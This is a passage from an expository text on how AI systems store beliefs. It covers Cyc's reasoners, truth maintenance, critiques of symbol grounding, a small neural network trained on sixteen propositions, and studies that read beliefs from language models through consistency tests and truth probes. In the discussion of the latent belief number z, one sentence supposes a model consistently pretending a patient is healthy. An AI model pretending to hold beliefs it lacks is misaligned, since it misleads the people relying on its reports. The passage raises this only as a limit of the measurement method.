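A general theorem prover, the kind of inference engine that Shakey used, could in principle work on any statement in CycL, but it was far too slow. So the staff added specialized reasoners, reaching 20 by 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. One of them handles chains such as Austin being in Texas, Texas in the United States, and so on up to the Milky Way. It works out all the links in advance, so Cyc can look up whether Austin is in the Milky Way in one step. Another balances chemical equations. At each stage Cyc uses the most efficient reasoner that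 can make progress, and stops when it runs out of time.

The general theorem prover remained as a last resort until Lenat noticed that more than a million queries in a row had reached it and timed out. The team switched it off about a decade before 2023, and the only effect Lenat reported was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

As early as 1995, Lenat wrote that Cyc gave up completeness, the guarantee of eventually finding everything its statements entail. The fast reasoners also use their own copies of statements, in other forms, so correcting the readable version will change Cyc's behaviour only if the copies change too.

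The Cyc team moved some knowledge into the reasoners. When an application was too slow, the team showed experts Cyc's chain of reasoning and asked how they avoided so many steps. The team often turned the answer into a new reasoner, much like the expert's shortcut in Cummins's repair example.

### Withdrawing a belief and what rested on it

A system that treats statements as true by default must be able to take conclusions back. The classic method comes from Jon Doyle's 1979 paper, *A Truth Maintenance System*. Doyle's program stores each belief with its reasons. A reason can depend on the system believing certain statements and not believing others. The system believes a statement as long as at least one of its reasons holds.

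Lenat and Marcus mention that teachers typically have sedentary jobs but gym teachers do not. Suppose a program that orders furniture for a school has these statements about a teacher called Nina.

| Statement | Reason to believe it | Held at first? | Held after the school reports that Nina teaches gym? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nina is a teacher. | The staff list | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Nina teaches gym. | None at first, then the school's report | No | Yes |
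| 3. Nina sits for most of the day. | The program believes 1 and does not believe 2. | Yes | No |
| 4. Nina needs a large desk. | The program believes 3. | Yes | No |
| 5. Nina has a bad back. | Nina's own word | Yes | Yes |
| 6. Nina needs a padded chair. | The program believes 3, or it believes 5. | Yes | Yes |

The program starts with five beliefs. It holds statement 3 only because it has no information on whether Nina teaches gym, so nothing contradicts the statement. After the school's report, the program withdraws statement 3 and then statement 4, which depended only on 3. It keeps statement 6 because Nina's bad back is a second reason for the chair. If the school then explains that it meant a different Nina, the program withdraws statement 2 and restores statements 3 and 4 without anyone re-entering them. Shakey's method could delete a belief that had lost its support but could not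 restore it this way.

The reasons must not be circular. If someone added Nina's need for a large desk as a reason to believe that she sits for most of the day, statements 3 and 4 could support each other even after the evidence for both was gone. Doyle's program therefore accepts a reason only if the beliefs behind it have independent support.

Truth maintenance also helps with contradictions. Suppose the program has heard nothing about gym but learns that Nina is on her feet all day. This contradicts statement 3, which depends on the absence of statement 2. Johan de Kleer's *An Assumption Based TMS* describes how such a system resolves a contradiction by finding a missing reason that would remove it. Here the system would supply a reason to believe that Nina teaches gym. This would restore consistency, but the belief might be false, since Nina might teach cookery. The record shows which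 assumption to suspect, but people may need to check it.

Cyc also records the support for its statements. Cycorp distinguishes statements that a user or an application asserted from those that Cyc deduced. A trained network has no such record, so changing a fact in one requires quite different methods. Even with a perfect record, a program can withdraw only its conclusions. If it has already ordered the desk, someone has to cancel the order. Lenat and Marcus suggest that in critical applications, a system may need to tell people when it retracts an earlier answer.

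### Forty years of work

Lenat's estimate of the task kept growing. In *CYC-O*, a WIRED interview, the interviewer noted that it had gone from one million rules to two million and then four million, and Lenat said that another 20 to 40 million items of common knowledge had to be added. David Auerbach, whom Afflictor quotes in *Unfortunately, Not All Facts Are So Clear-Cut*, reports a figure of 100 million from Lenat. *One Genius’ Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016), a WIRED profile, and *Dimensions of Commonsense Knowledge* (2021), a study of commonsense resources, give sizes for later years. The sources do not all count the same things, so the table shows growth only roughly.

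| Year | Size of the knowledge base | Labour so far | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | About 1 million statements | 100 person-years | Lenat |
| 2006 | More than 2.2 million | About 900 person-years | Matuszek and colleagues |
| 2016 | 15 million rules | Not given | *One Genius’ Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* |
| 2021 | 25 million rules and statements | Not given | *Dimensions of Commonsense Knowledge* |
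| 2023 | Tens of millions | 2,000 person-years | Lenat and Marcus |

Cycorp puts spending over roughly the first decade at $100 million. Yuxi Liu puts the total at $200 million in a history of the project, which the blog mjtsai (2025) excerpts in *Obituary for Cyc*.

Part of the labour was writing rules for exceptions, since, as Auerbach points out, "Cats have four legs" is false of some cats. Adding people did not help, because Cycorp found that larger teams generally got less done in total. Despite the planned change to learning by reading, people still checked each statement by hand in 2023, although software helped them find and enter statements.

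Lenat's defence was that one general statement can replace a great many specific ones. Recording separately that no moose is a mouse, and so on for every other pair among 10,000 common kinds of living thing, would take on the order of a hundred million statements. The staff instead gave Cyc the biological classification and one rule, that two groups share no members unless one falls within the other. Lenat and Marcus calculate that Cyc could generate tens of billions of new conclusions in a single step of reasoning, but this figure doesn't measure how often Cyc can answer a question that someone needs to ask.

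Several organizations used Cyc. The 2016 WIRED profile reports that the bank Goldman Sachs had used it for internal monitoring. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reports that the company Lucid was working with the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital group, to find patients for clinical studies. A doctor would type a request in English, and the system was meant to return suitable patients and its reasons for choosing them. The staff had to add medical knowledge for this, so it is hard to tell how much Cyc's common-sense knowledge contributed.

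Outsiders had little chance to test Cyc. Stephen Wolfram, who developed the question-answering system Wolfram|Alpha, recalls in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023) that Lenat promised him access several times and never provided it. Ernest Davis and Marcus, in a passage quoted in *Commonsense Reasoning, Commonsense Knowledge, and The SP Theory of Intelligence* (2016), called for someone to describe and evaluate Cyc systematically. The lack of an evaluation matters most for the claim that Cyc would overcome brittleness, the tendency of expert systems to fail just outside their subject. Lenat and Marcus concede that Cyc's knowledge "is often not deep and broad enough", so Cyc could also fail outside the areas it covered well.

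Lenat died in August 2023. Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) report in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* that the project continues, and Cycorp sells software that helps hospitals and supply chains make decisions. Liu nevertheless judges that Cyc failed, because the breakthrough Lenat repeatedly predicted never came. Cycorp's survival shows that customers will pay for its software, which is compatible with Liu's judgment because Lenat's aim was general intelligence.

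### What the symbols mean to the machine

Some critics doubted that Cyc would understand its statements, however many it had. *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), which the computer scientist Drew McDermott wrote before Cyc began, warned his colleagues about suggestive names. A programmer who calls a procedure UNDERSTAND may come to believe that it understands something. McDermott advised calling it G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone was still convinced. Renamed this way, the statement about Luther becomes something like `(G1 G2 G3 G4 40)`, and only its connections to other statements still make it look like a belief about students.

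Cyc has many such connections, but critics complained that its public version, OpenCyc, contained thousands of relations with few facts or rules attached. Matuszek and colleagues agree that this criticism has some merit, but reply that the restrictions on each relation, such as the one that prevents a number from having a mother, also define much of its meaning.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argued that connections between symbols could never be enough to give them meaning. *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) compares a system that has only these connections to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each word leads to more words, never to the things they stand for. Harnad proposed grounding the basic symbols in the ability to recognize things through the senses, perhaps with the help of neural networks. Cyc's statements about horses had no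 such grounding, whereas Shakey's statement about BOX3 was linked to the box by a camera that had detected it.

Brian Cantwell Smith, who had formulated the knowledge representation hypothesis, criticized Cyc in *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia* (1991). He was responding to an article in which Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum argued that intelligence depends above all on having a lot of knowledge. Smith objected that they went from this broad claim to the details of a knowledge base without addressing the difficult questions in between, such as what gives a stored statement its meaning. He held that meaning depends partly on use and circumstances, as it does for "now" and "here", and that an intelligent system has to take part in the world it represents, which Cyc left to its users.

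Lenat and Feigenbaum's general answer was to build such systems and see what they can do. Microtheories later met part of Smith's objection. Lenat describes one that covers a single point in a conversation, where "now" and "he" have definite meanings, although something still has to tell Cyc which point the conversation has reached. On the senses, Lenat and Marcus reply that many applications need little or no contact with physical things. They also admit that it may be impossible to express, even in English, what a cat looks like or how to use a can opener.

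This reply seems adequate for software that searches hospital records, because people connect the symbols to actual patients when they enter the data. It is much weaker for a robot. McDermott's warning applies to both, since someone inspecting the system may read an English word in a statement and assume that the system can do more with that word than its other statements allow. MYCIN's term "significance" misled readers in a similar way.

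### Everyday questions without a list of facts

The sentence about the police and the demonstrators is of a type that later became a standard test. In 2011 Hector Levesque, co-author of the textbook with the two colour programs, proposed a set of such sentence pairs, the Winograd Schema Challenge. In 2019 Lenat offered to team up with Wolfram to solve them. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2023), by Kocijan, Davis, Marcus and colleagues, reports that by 2019 several language models, with extra training on this kind of problem, had answered more than 90% correctly. The paper does not accept the scores as proof that the models had common sense. But the models had learned from the statistics of text, which Lenat had predicted in 1995 would not resolve such questions.

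In 2025, Chaudhri and colleagues reported that AI had made significant progress on many tasks Lenat had planned for Cyc, including translation, speech understanding, and spelling and grammar correction. They credited much of this progress to neural networks, automated agents and knowledge graphs (large collections of simple facts about people, places and things). They also found that language models perform very well on tasks that require knowledge of the world. Wolfram suspects that a language model could now generate many of the statements that Cyc's staff entered by hand.

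A network could therefore escape Lenat's circular problem in a way he had not expected, by learning to read and acquiring common sense at the same time, from the same text. This knowledge is stored in the network's weights, and Chaudhri and colleagues note that it has been difficult to guarantee how and when a model will use it. They still see a need for knowledge that people can check, for example in planning a robot's tasks or identifying false claims.

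### Joining the two kinds of system

Lenat and Marcus argued in 2023 that a trustworthy AI would need to combine a system like Cyc with a language model. They listed sixteen abilities it should have, including explaining its answers, revising its beliefs and keeping track of contexts. Chatbots at the time did poorly on most of these. One answered that Romeo commits suicide at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, then that there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. Cyc could not converse nearly as well or as quickly as the chatbots.

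In their proposal, Cyc would check a language model's claims and reject false ones. It would also draw further conclusions from a conversation and supply reasons and sources. It could generate millions of obvious truths that people seldom write down, such as the fact that people believe cats can breathe, and developers could train future models on them. The language model would translate English into CycL, so people would have to write fewer statements by hand.

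Translating English into Cyc's formal language is the weak point. When the Cyc team asked GPT-3, an early language model, to translate a question about whether "you" had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date, the result looked nearly right, but it had the date, not the person, touching the object. Sound reasoning from a mistranslated statement gives a well-supported answer to the wrong question. Lenat and Marcus suggested using Cyc's own statements as training material. Cyc could already turn them into passable English, so a model could practise translating them back, and comparing its translations with the originals would reveal its mistakes.

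In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, Cyc took statistical links between genetic mutations and diseases and searched for a chain of causes that could explain each one. One chain from a mutation to early osteoporosis predicted slightly raised vitamin D levels, which researchers could look for in patients' records to test whether the link was real. But if Cyc explained a language model's answer in the same way, it would give reasons to accept the answer without showing how the model had produced it.

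*Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (Tudor, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes pairing Cyc with a language model as only an idea for the future. The paper pursues the same aim with s(CASP), an openly available reasoner that relies on a few general mechanisms instead of Cyc's 1,100 reasoners. Like Prolog, s(CASP) works backwards from a question, and it can print its reasoning in English. Researchers have used it to advise doctors on chronic heart failure and to plan household tasks in a simulated home. In 2025, Chaudhri and colleagues were still planning to go further and build an open successor to Cyc, with modules of knowledge that engineers could install as easily as other software.

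In one of the chatbots that Tudor and colleagues describe, a language model translates what the user types into logical statements, s(CASP) reasons with them, and the model turns the result into English. When the conversation is about *Titanic*, s(CASP) can propose *Catch Me If You Can* as the next topic, because both films star Leonardo DiCaprio and a rule links films that share an actor. An engineer can read that rule, and deleting it would stop s(CASP) from reaching the suggestion this way. The language model also writes some of the rules, including one that links *Titanic* to a Batman film because the hero sacrifices himself for others. These rules are explicit beliefs too, but they come from a trained network, so unless someone checks them, they lack the review that Cycorp's staff gave every statement in Cyc.

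## A small network trained on sixteen propositions

McCarthy objected that a simple change has no simple counterpart inside a neural network. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) give the clearest demonstration of this in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*. They trained a tiny network to judge sixteen sentences such as "Dogs have fur", then argued that if human memory works the way this network does, people have no beliefs in the ordinary sense of the word.

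### Which belief did the work

The argument by Ramsey and colleagues depends on propositional modularity, the claim that beliefs are separate, have readable content and individually cause behaviour. They think common sense takes this claim for granted, and they illustrate it with two stories.

Alice wants to send e-mail and believes she can do it from her office. She also wants to talk to her research assistant and believes he is at the office. Either reason would be enough for her to go. According to common sense, she could have gone on this occasion only to see the assistant, even though she would have gone to send the e-mail if he had been away.

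In the other story, a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train no longer runs. He concludes that the butler is lying. He may have reasoned from his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both. According to common sense, one of these happened, even if nobody ever finds out which.

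MYCIN recorded which rule had led to each conclusion, so its records could show whether a particular belief had contributed. Many psychologists' models of human memory also make this possible. In a semantic network, each proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts it involves. Ramsey and colleagues draw part of one such network twice, the second time with one proposition missing and everything else unchanged. When the network answers a question, activity spreads along the links and may reach the answer without passing through the node for "cats have paws". In that case, the belief about paws was stored but had no effect on the answer.

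### Sixteen sentences in 73 numbers

Network A has sixteen input units, one output unit, and four hidden units between them. The first eight inputs encode the animal and the last eight encode the property attributed to it, so "Dogs have fur" becomes 11000011 00001111. The table lists the codes and the correct answer for each training sentence.

| | Dogs `11000011` | Cats `11001100` | Fish `11110000` |
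|---|---|---|---|
| have fur `00001111` | True | True | Not in training |
| have paws `00110011` | True | True | Not in training |
| have fleas `00111111` | True | True | False |
| have legs `00111100` | True | Not in training | False |
| have scales `00110000` | False | Not in training | True |
| have fins `00001100` | False | False | True |
| have gills `00000011` | Not in training | False | True |

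Each hidden unit, like the output unit, has a number of its own called a bias, which it adds to its weighted total. The output is therefore:

output = f(c + v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + v₃h₃ + v₄h₄)

Here h₁ to h₄ are the activity levels of the hidden units, v₁ to v₄ are weights, c is the bias, and f is a fixed function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. Training continued until the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. Judged by its answers, the trained network believes that dogs have fur and that fish do not have legs.

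It is hard to say where the network stores these beliefs. If every unit feeds every unit in the next layer, as is usual, the network has 64 weights from the inputs, four more to the output, and five biases, for a total of 73 numbers. The sentence "Dogs have fins" turns on six inputs. An input of zero adds nothing, so the answer depends on 24 of the first 64 weights and on the other nine numbers. "Dogs have fur" turns on the same six inputs and two others, so all 33 numbers that produce the answer "false" about fins also contribute to the answer "true" about fur. An engineer who adjusted one of them to change the first answer would also change the calculation behind the second.

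Ramsey and colleagues conclude that no part of Network A stores any particular proposition. When the network classifies "dogs have legs" as true, they think it makes no sense to ask whether its information about fur played a role, because the same numbers encode its information about both legs and fur.

They then trained Network B on the same sixteen sentences and a seventeenth, "Fish have eggs". Adding this sentence to a semantic network would add one node. Networks A and B instead differ in many places, and none of the differences is a statement about eggs.

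This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. Training normally starts from random weights, so two networks trained separately on the same sixteen sentences would probably also differ throughout. A more informative test would start from the finished Network A, train it on the extra sentence, and see how much changed. The overlap within Network A doesn't depend on this comparison and is stronger evidence.

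People who believe that snow in the mountains delays the train, and who learn that it has snowed there, will typically expect the train to be late. Common-sense generalizations like this one assume that everyone who holds the belief is alike in some respect that matters. Networks A and B both treat "Dogs have fur" as true, as would countless others trained on slightly different lists, but Ramsey and colleagues conclude that these networks share no feature that can be described in terms of weights and units. A method for finding the belief in one network might therefore be useless for the next.

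### Sentences it had never seen

Network A correctly accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", neither of which was in its training. This counts against some critics' objection that such a network could only repeat what it had learned. The three animals and seven attributes allow 21 sentences, so training left out five. Ramsey and colleagues report the answers to these two, and random answers would both be right one time in four.

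"Cats have legs" does not follow logically from the sixteen training sentences, so it isn't an entailed belief like the second colour program's belief that grass is green. The most likely explanation is that the answers for cats and dogs matched wherever training included both, and the network extended that pattern to legs.

### If memory works like this

Ramsey and colleagues argue only that people would lack beliefs if the best account of human memory turned out to be a certain kind of network. The network would have to spread each piece of information over many weights, and its hidden units must have no natural interpretation as symbols for things. It would also have to be a model of thinking itself. If it only described how a more traditional kind of memory is implemented, both accounts could be true.

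Beliefs could exist even if common sense is wrong about them. Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets, but Copernicus still accepted that they existed when he replaced Ptolemy's theory. Chemists, however, concluded that phlogiston, the substance once thought to escape from burning things, does not exist, because nothing in the new chemistry was similar enough to it. Ramsey and colleagues think that if such networks are correct models of memory, beliefs don't exist either, though they admit that no precise rule separates the two kinds of case. They also point out that someone who is certain that people have beliefs can use the argument as a reason to reject such networks as models of memory.

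Dennett and others doubted that the method would work for a few thousand propositions, let alone a few hundred thousand. Language models have since removed that doubt, at least for machines. The complaint that Network A would need retraining to learn even one new fact has held up better, since Henry can remember that the car keys are in the refrigerator just from being told. Ramsey and colleagues could leave such complaints unanswered because their claim is conditional, and a network's failure as a model of memory doesn't refute it.

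### Looking for the beliefs somewhere else

Network A might store its propositions separately in a way that nobody has noticed. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, making the sentence hard to find there, but someone who knew the system well enough could still erase only that sentence. Ramsey and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out something similar in a network, and that its discovery would seriously undermine their argument. They reply that critics have to give some reason to expect it.

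A more specific suggestion is that the beliefs are in the activity of the hidden units. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. These values are the coordinates of a point in four-dimensional space. Each sentence has its own point, although the network uses the same weights for all of them.

Ramsey and colleagues answer that beliefs last. Most readers have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, even while thinking about other things. Network A has only one pattern of activity at a time, and the pattern for "Dogs have fur" exists only while the network is processing that sentence. Their answer seems right about beliefs in the ordinary sense, but someone who wants to know what a system is treating as true while it chooses an action could still learn a lot from a temporary pattern. Researchers now train probes to read such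 patterns in language models.

The belief could also be a lasting tendency to produce the pattern, much as sugar is soluble even when there is no water nearby. Network A always has this tendency, but it always has its other tendencies too, and they all come from the same weights. If Clouseau's memory worked this way, he would have one tendency to produce the pattern for the hotel and another to produce the pattern for the train, and this account would not explain how one tendency could lead him to suspect the butler while the other did nothing.

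### Taking a belief away to see what changes

The philosopher Andy Clark proposed that a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. This test does not require finding a separate part for each belief. For example, someone who sees a car crash and calls the emergency services would still have called without the belief that cats have fur, but not without the belief that there had been a crash.

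Stich, in *Do True Believers Exist?*, replied with the example of Clouseau. Even if only the belief about the train led Clouseau to conclude that the butler was lying, without it he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. Clark's test would then wrongly imply that the belief about the train did not cause his conclusion.

This is a problem for anyone who tests a system by changing a belief and watching what it does, even if the system's beliefs are explicit. In the school furniture example, Nina needs a padded chair both because she sits all day and because she has a bad back. Deleting her bad back from the knowledge base would not cancel the chair. The truth maintenance program records both reasons, so an engineer can look up that her back was one of them, which the deletion did not show. An engineer who had only a network's answers could remove the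 two beliefs separately and then together. That would show that either belief was sufficient, but not which one the network had used. To find that out, the engineer would have to follow the steps between the beliefs and the answer.

Clark's test also requires a clear idea of what the system would be like without the belief. The knowledge base would be the same list with one line missing. For Network A, infinitely many settings of the 73 numbers no longer give "true" for "Dogs have fur", and these settings differ in their answers to other sentences. The result of the test therefore depends on which setting the engineer picks.

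### Causes that are spread out

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, finds a gap in the original argument. Ramsey and colleagues argue that because no separate part of the network represents a given proposition, the representation of that proposition cannot be a cause. This follows only if causes must be separate parts, and they give no argument for that. Egan compares beliefs with the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which causes the disease even if its chemical components do not form a natural unit for a biochemist. The example is awkward because biochemists traced the disease to a single change in haemoglobin in the 1950s, but Egan's reasoning doesn't depend on it.

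Egan is right that something spread out can be a cause. A storm is spread out, and it can sink a ship. Network A poses a harder problem because its storage is also superposed, meaning that the same weights hold many propositions at once. The word processor's sentence is spread out too, but no other sentence occupies the same places in memory, so it can be erased on its own. When two beliefs share their weights, it is unclear how one could have an effect while the other has none.

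In *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology*, Forster and Saidel (1994) identified an assumption behind the original argument, that if a set of units and connections is active, everything stored in it is active too. They built a network as a counterexample. Egan describes it as a very simple network with spread-out storage, in which a single representation can still be added or deleted.

A defender of the original argument can answer that no feature of this network is both spread out and able to act separately. Even if this criticism is correct, the defender must now argue about how a particular network works, and can no longer rely only on the fact that two propositions share units.

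Forster and Saidel concluded that belief psychology and neural networks are complementary, and that each has its own limitations. On this view, a theorist who finds no symbols in Network A can still think the network does something interesting, and can keep explaining what people do by their beliefs. For example, the network could explain how people quickly recognize familiar facts, while beliefs could explain why Alice went to her office.

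### Whether belief ever required separate parts

The argument also fails if common sense never assumed propositional modularity. In *Dealing in Futures*, Clark holds that when we say someone believes something, we are commenting on what the whole person knows and can do. He expects the brain to divide this work among many specialized networks, none of which deals with anything as familiar as "the mouse is eating sesame seeds". The description of the person would still be just as true. This view is close to Dennett's intentional stance and has the same limit for an inspector.

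Egan keeps more of the ordinary view, holding that beliefs are internal causes but that common sense includes no view about how the brain or any other system produces them. Children of six or seven explain what other people do by their beliefs and wants, and there is no evidence that these children have any theory about how memory is organized. A robot that Martians steered by remote control would not count as a believer, however human it seemed, because its behaviour would not come from its own internal states. Network A meets this condition, since its answers come from its own internal states.

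In *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*, Bogdan presents Ramsey and colleagues with a dilemma. If ordinary people assume only that something in the head makes beliefs possible, no discovery about networks could refute them. If they assume that the machinery consists of separate, sentence-like parts, such a discovery could, but Bogdan sees no good evidence that they assume this.

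Corbí (1993) offers a compromise in *Classical and Connectionist Models*. Corbí agrees that one belief can cause an action while another is idle, but points out that no belief explains anything without a large background of other beliefs, wants and skills. Beliefs are therefore only partly separate. Corbí argues that networks could have beliefs of this kind if they had distinct modules and could store most new information with small changes to their weights. Network A has neither feature, but nothing in its design rules them out for other networks.

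Stich gave up part of the original position within a year or so. In his reply to Clark, he argued that if common sense is badly wrong about beliefs, the question of whether they exist probably has no definite answer, because the ordinary notion of what a word refers to gives no guidance in such cases. In *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism* (1994), Stich reviewed a book in which Clark added that having beliefs requires being conscious and being able to recognize one's own mistakes in using a concept. Stich objected that this seemed to deny beliefs to his cat. He also criticized everyone in the debate, including himself, for making claims about what ordinary people think without asking them.

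Much of this dispute does not affect an engineer's work. If Egan or Clark is right, Network A's successors have beliefs, but an engineer who wants to delete one belief still has to deal with 33 numbers that are also used for another. The demonstration matters for inspection because of how the network stores information, which does not depend on how belief is defined.

### Questions for larger networks

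Some of the disagreements are about facts that researchers can check in much larger networks. Network A had only four hidden units for sixteen sentences, so it had little room to store them separately. A network with billions of weights might store some facts more separately, as the word processor does, and Ramsey and colleagues accepted that finding this would count heavily against them. Researchers can look for patterns of activity that go with a particular proposition in many contexts. They can also try to change one fact by editing the weights, then check whether the network's other answers stay the same.

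Clouseau's case suggests a stricter experiment. Researchers could give a language model a story in which two separate facts each show that the butler is lying, then alter the internal activity that seems to represent one of those facts while the model works out its answer. If they could trace the effect through the later steps, they might be able to tell which fact the model had used. Ramsey and colleagues thought that question had no clear meaning for Network A.

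The outcome would depend partly on what the researchers accepted as a match. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins* (2025), a study of when a system counts as carrying out a particular procedure, warns that loose standards for matching a description to a network can lead to too many claims about what the network represents. Researchers could probably find "Dogs have fur" in a network that had never stored it if they had enough freedom to choose which combinations of units to count.

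## Reading beliefs from a language model

Ramsey and colleagues could not point to the part of Network A that held "Dogs have fur", although the network had only 73 numbers. A language model has billions, but researchers have still looked for its beliefs in its answers and its internal activity.

### One number behind sixteen answers

A doctor who thinks a patient probably has kidney disease will give that diagnosis a high probability if asked, order a test, and accept a bet on it at suitable odds. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested nine language models for this kind of consistency on three subjects, with 500 cases for each.

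| Subject | What the model received | What it had to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney disease | A patient's profile from a US health survey | Whether the patient has chronic kidney disease |
| Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf | The record of a game, as one ordinary player saw it | Whether a certain other player is a werewolf |
| Social science | The description of a survey experiment with two conditions | Whether the average result was higher in condition A than in condition B |

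One patient was a 70-year-old man of normal weight who reported no diabetes or high blood pressure. The researchers put 16 separate questions to each model about each case. Three asked how likely the disease was, with answers given as a number, on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or as a choice of five ranges. One asked whether to screen the patient. The other twelve asked for a decision under a stated rule. Some rules set a threshold, such as screening the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%. Others offered a bet, such as one that gains four points if the patient has the disease and loses one if not. The rest weighted the possible errors, such as by counting missing a sick patient as four times as bad as screening a healthy one. To get the best average result, a model should say yes in all three examples whenever the probability is above 20%.

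Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a single hidden number, z, lay behind all 16 answers about a case. It runs from 0 to 1, and they interpret it as the model's degree of belief. The probability that the model states should be close to z on average. For a yes-or-no decision a, where a = 1 means yes, they used this formula:

logit Pr(a=1|z) = α + β logit(z)

The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds. The log odds of a "yes" rise linearly with the log odds of the belief. β, which is always positive, sets how sharply the model switches from no to yes, and α and β together set where it switches.

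Suppose that α is 2.77 and β is 2 for the question with the 20% threshold, and that z is one third for a certain patient. The odds are then 1 to 2, and their logarithm is −0.69. The formula gives 2.77 − 1.38 = 1.39, which is the logarithm of odds of about 4 to 1, so the model should recommend screening about 80% of the time. If z were 0.2, the formula would give 0, which means even odds of recommending screening, so this imaginary model switches exactly at the 20% threshold in its instructions.

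The researchers estimated α and β for each question from one set of cases. In new cases, they worked out z from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For instance, they predicted the 13 decisions from the three answers about likelihood, and did the reverse. They scored the predictions by concordance, which measures how often the prediction puts two cases in the right order and is 0.5 for guessing. The most capable models scored about 0.8 to 0.95, and the weaker ones scored much lower. Allowing two hidden numbers per case, or a more flexible curve, did not detectably improve the predictions.

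Fitting a separate α and β for each question could hide a lot of inconsistency between questions. Smolin and Wilder therefore tried another version of the formula that takes the switching point from the instructions, so that they could apply it to kinds of question they had not used to fit it. They could then fit it to questions about thresholds and costs and predict bets, or fit it to questions about kidney disease and Werewolf and predict answers about social science. Predictions for the most capable models remained highly accurate even when both the form and the subject of the question were new, but those for the weaker models became much worse.

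Wording also affected weaker models, which often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to act on an equivalent threshold. This effect was largely absent in the strongest models. For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined, so an engineer who wants to predict such a model's decision about a patient can mostly rely on asking for that probability.

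In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) doubted that behaviour alone would reveal stable beliefs in a language model. One of their reasons was that a model cannot collect its winnings, so offering it a bet tests nothing. The newer results weaken that doubt for capable models and yes-or-no questions, because these models treated imaginary bets much like other forms of the same decision.

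### Beliefs that change during reasoning

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and the text varies from one run to the next. To measure how much this affects the answers, Smolin and Wilder had two models write five separate passages of reasoning about each of 30 cases per subject. After each passage, they asked the model for a probability five times. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the passages.

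A model's answers after one passage helped to predict its decisions after another, presumably because the weights were the same, but answers given after the same passage usually predicted those decisions better. This behaviour suggests that a model's belief about a patient comes partly from training and partly from the current conversation. Someone who asks the model about the patient in a new conversation may therefore get an answer that differs from the belief guiding the patient's care.

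These experiments support using z to predict a model's answers, but they don't establish how the model produces them. The number z is part of the researchers' statistical description, and nothing in the network has to correspond to it. A model could work out each of the 16 answers from the patient's profile using a different method, and the answers would still agree if every method was a good one. This is Dennett's point about the intentional stance, that attributing beliefs to a system can predict its behaviour without showing how the system works inside. The method also assumes that the answers are sincere. If a model consistently pretended to think that a patient was healthy, z would reflect the pretended belief rather than the model's actual one.

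### How to train a truth probe

When a language model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a list of thousands of numbers for every token, which is a word or part of a word. A truth probe is a simple classifier that takes one of these lists and estimates whether the sentence is true.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes a typical method. Researchers collect statements they know to be true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France." They run the model on each statement and save the list of numbers for the last token at a chosen layer. A training program then uses 70% of the statements to look for a weight for each number in the list, so that the weighted sum is positive for true statements and negative for false ones. The researchers test the resulting probe on the other 30%.

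If the list had only two numbers and the probe's weights were 2 and −1, the activity (0.6, 0.3) would give 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, so the probe would classify the statement as true. The activity (0.1, 0.5) would give −0.3, which the probe would classify as false. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activity, and researchers call this a truth direction.

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that correctly classified 94% of test statements as true or false from the activity in layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, a small model. The probe never receives the statements, so the activity must carry information about whether they are true.

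A state can carry information without being a belief. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) point out that tracks in the snow carry information about which animals have passed, though the snow has no knowledge of them. They add that a false belief is defective even if it is useful. A model trained only to predict text succeeds when it matches the text, whether or not the text is true, so they argue that its internal states are not beliefs. Further training that rewards truthful answers could turn these states into beliefs.

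Herrmann and Levinstein reject a similar argument, because the goal of a process does not determine how the process reaches it. Natural selection favoured reproduction, yet people came to track the truth about many things because doing so helped them reproduce. In the same way, a model might track what is true because this helps it predict text. The two positions differ on which states count as beliefs, but under both, an accurate probe is not sufficient evidence of belief.

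### Four standards for an internal belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards that an internal representation should meet to count as a belief. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

| Standard | What it requires | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The probe's readings are mostly right on subjects where the model ought to have true beliefs. | The probe classifies simple facts about cities no better than chance. |
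| Coherence | The readings fit together logically and do not depend on wording. | The probe marks both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true. |
| Uniformity | The same method works on different subjects. | The probe works for cities but not for numbers. |
| Use | The model uses the representation, in the way a belief is used, to work out its output. | Changing the representation has no effect on what the model does. |

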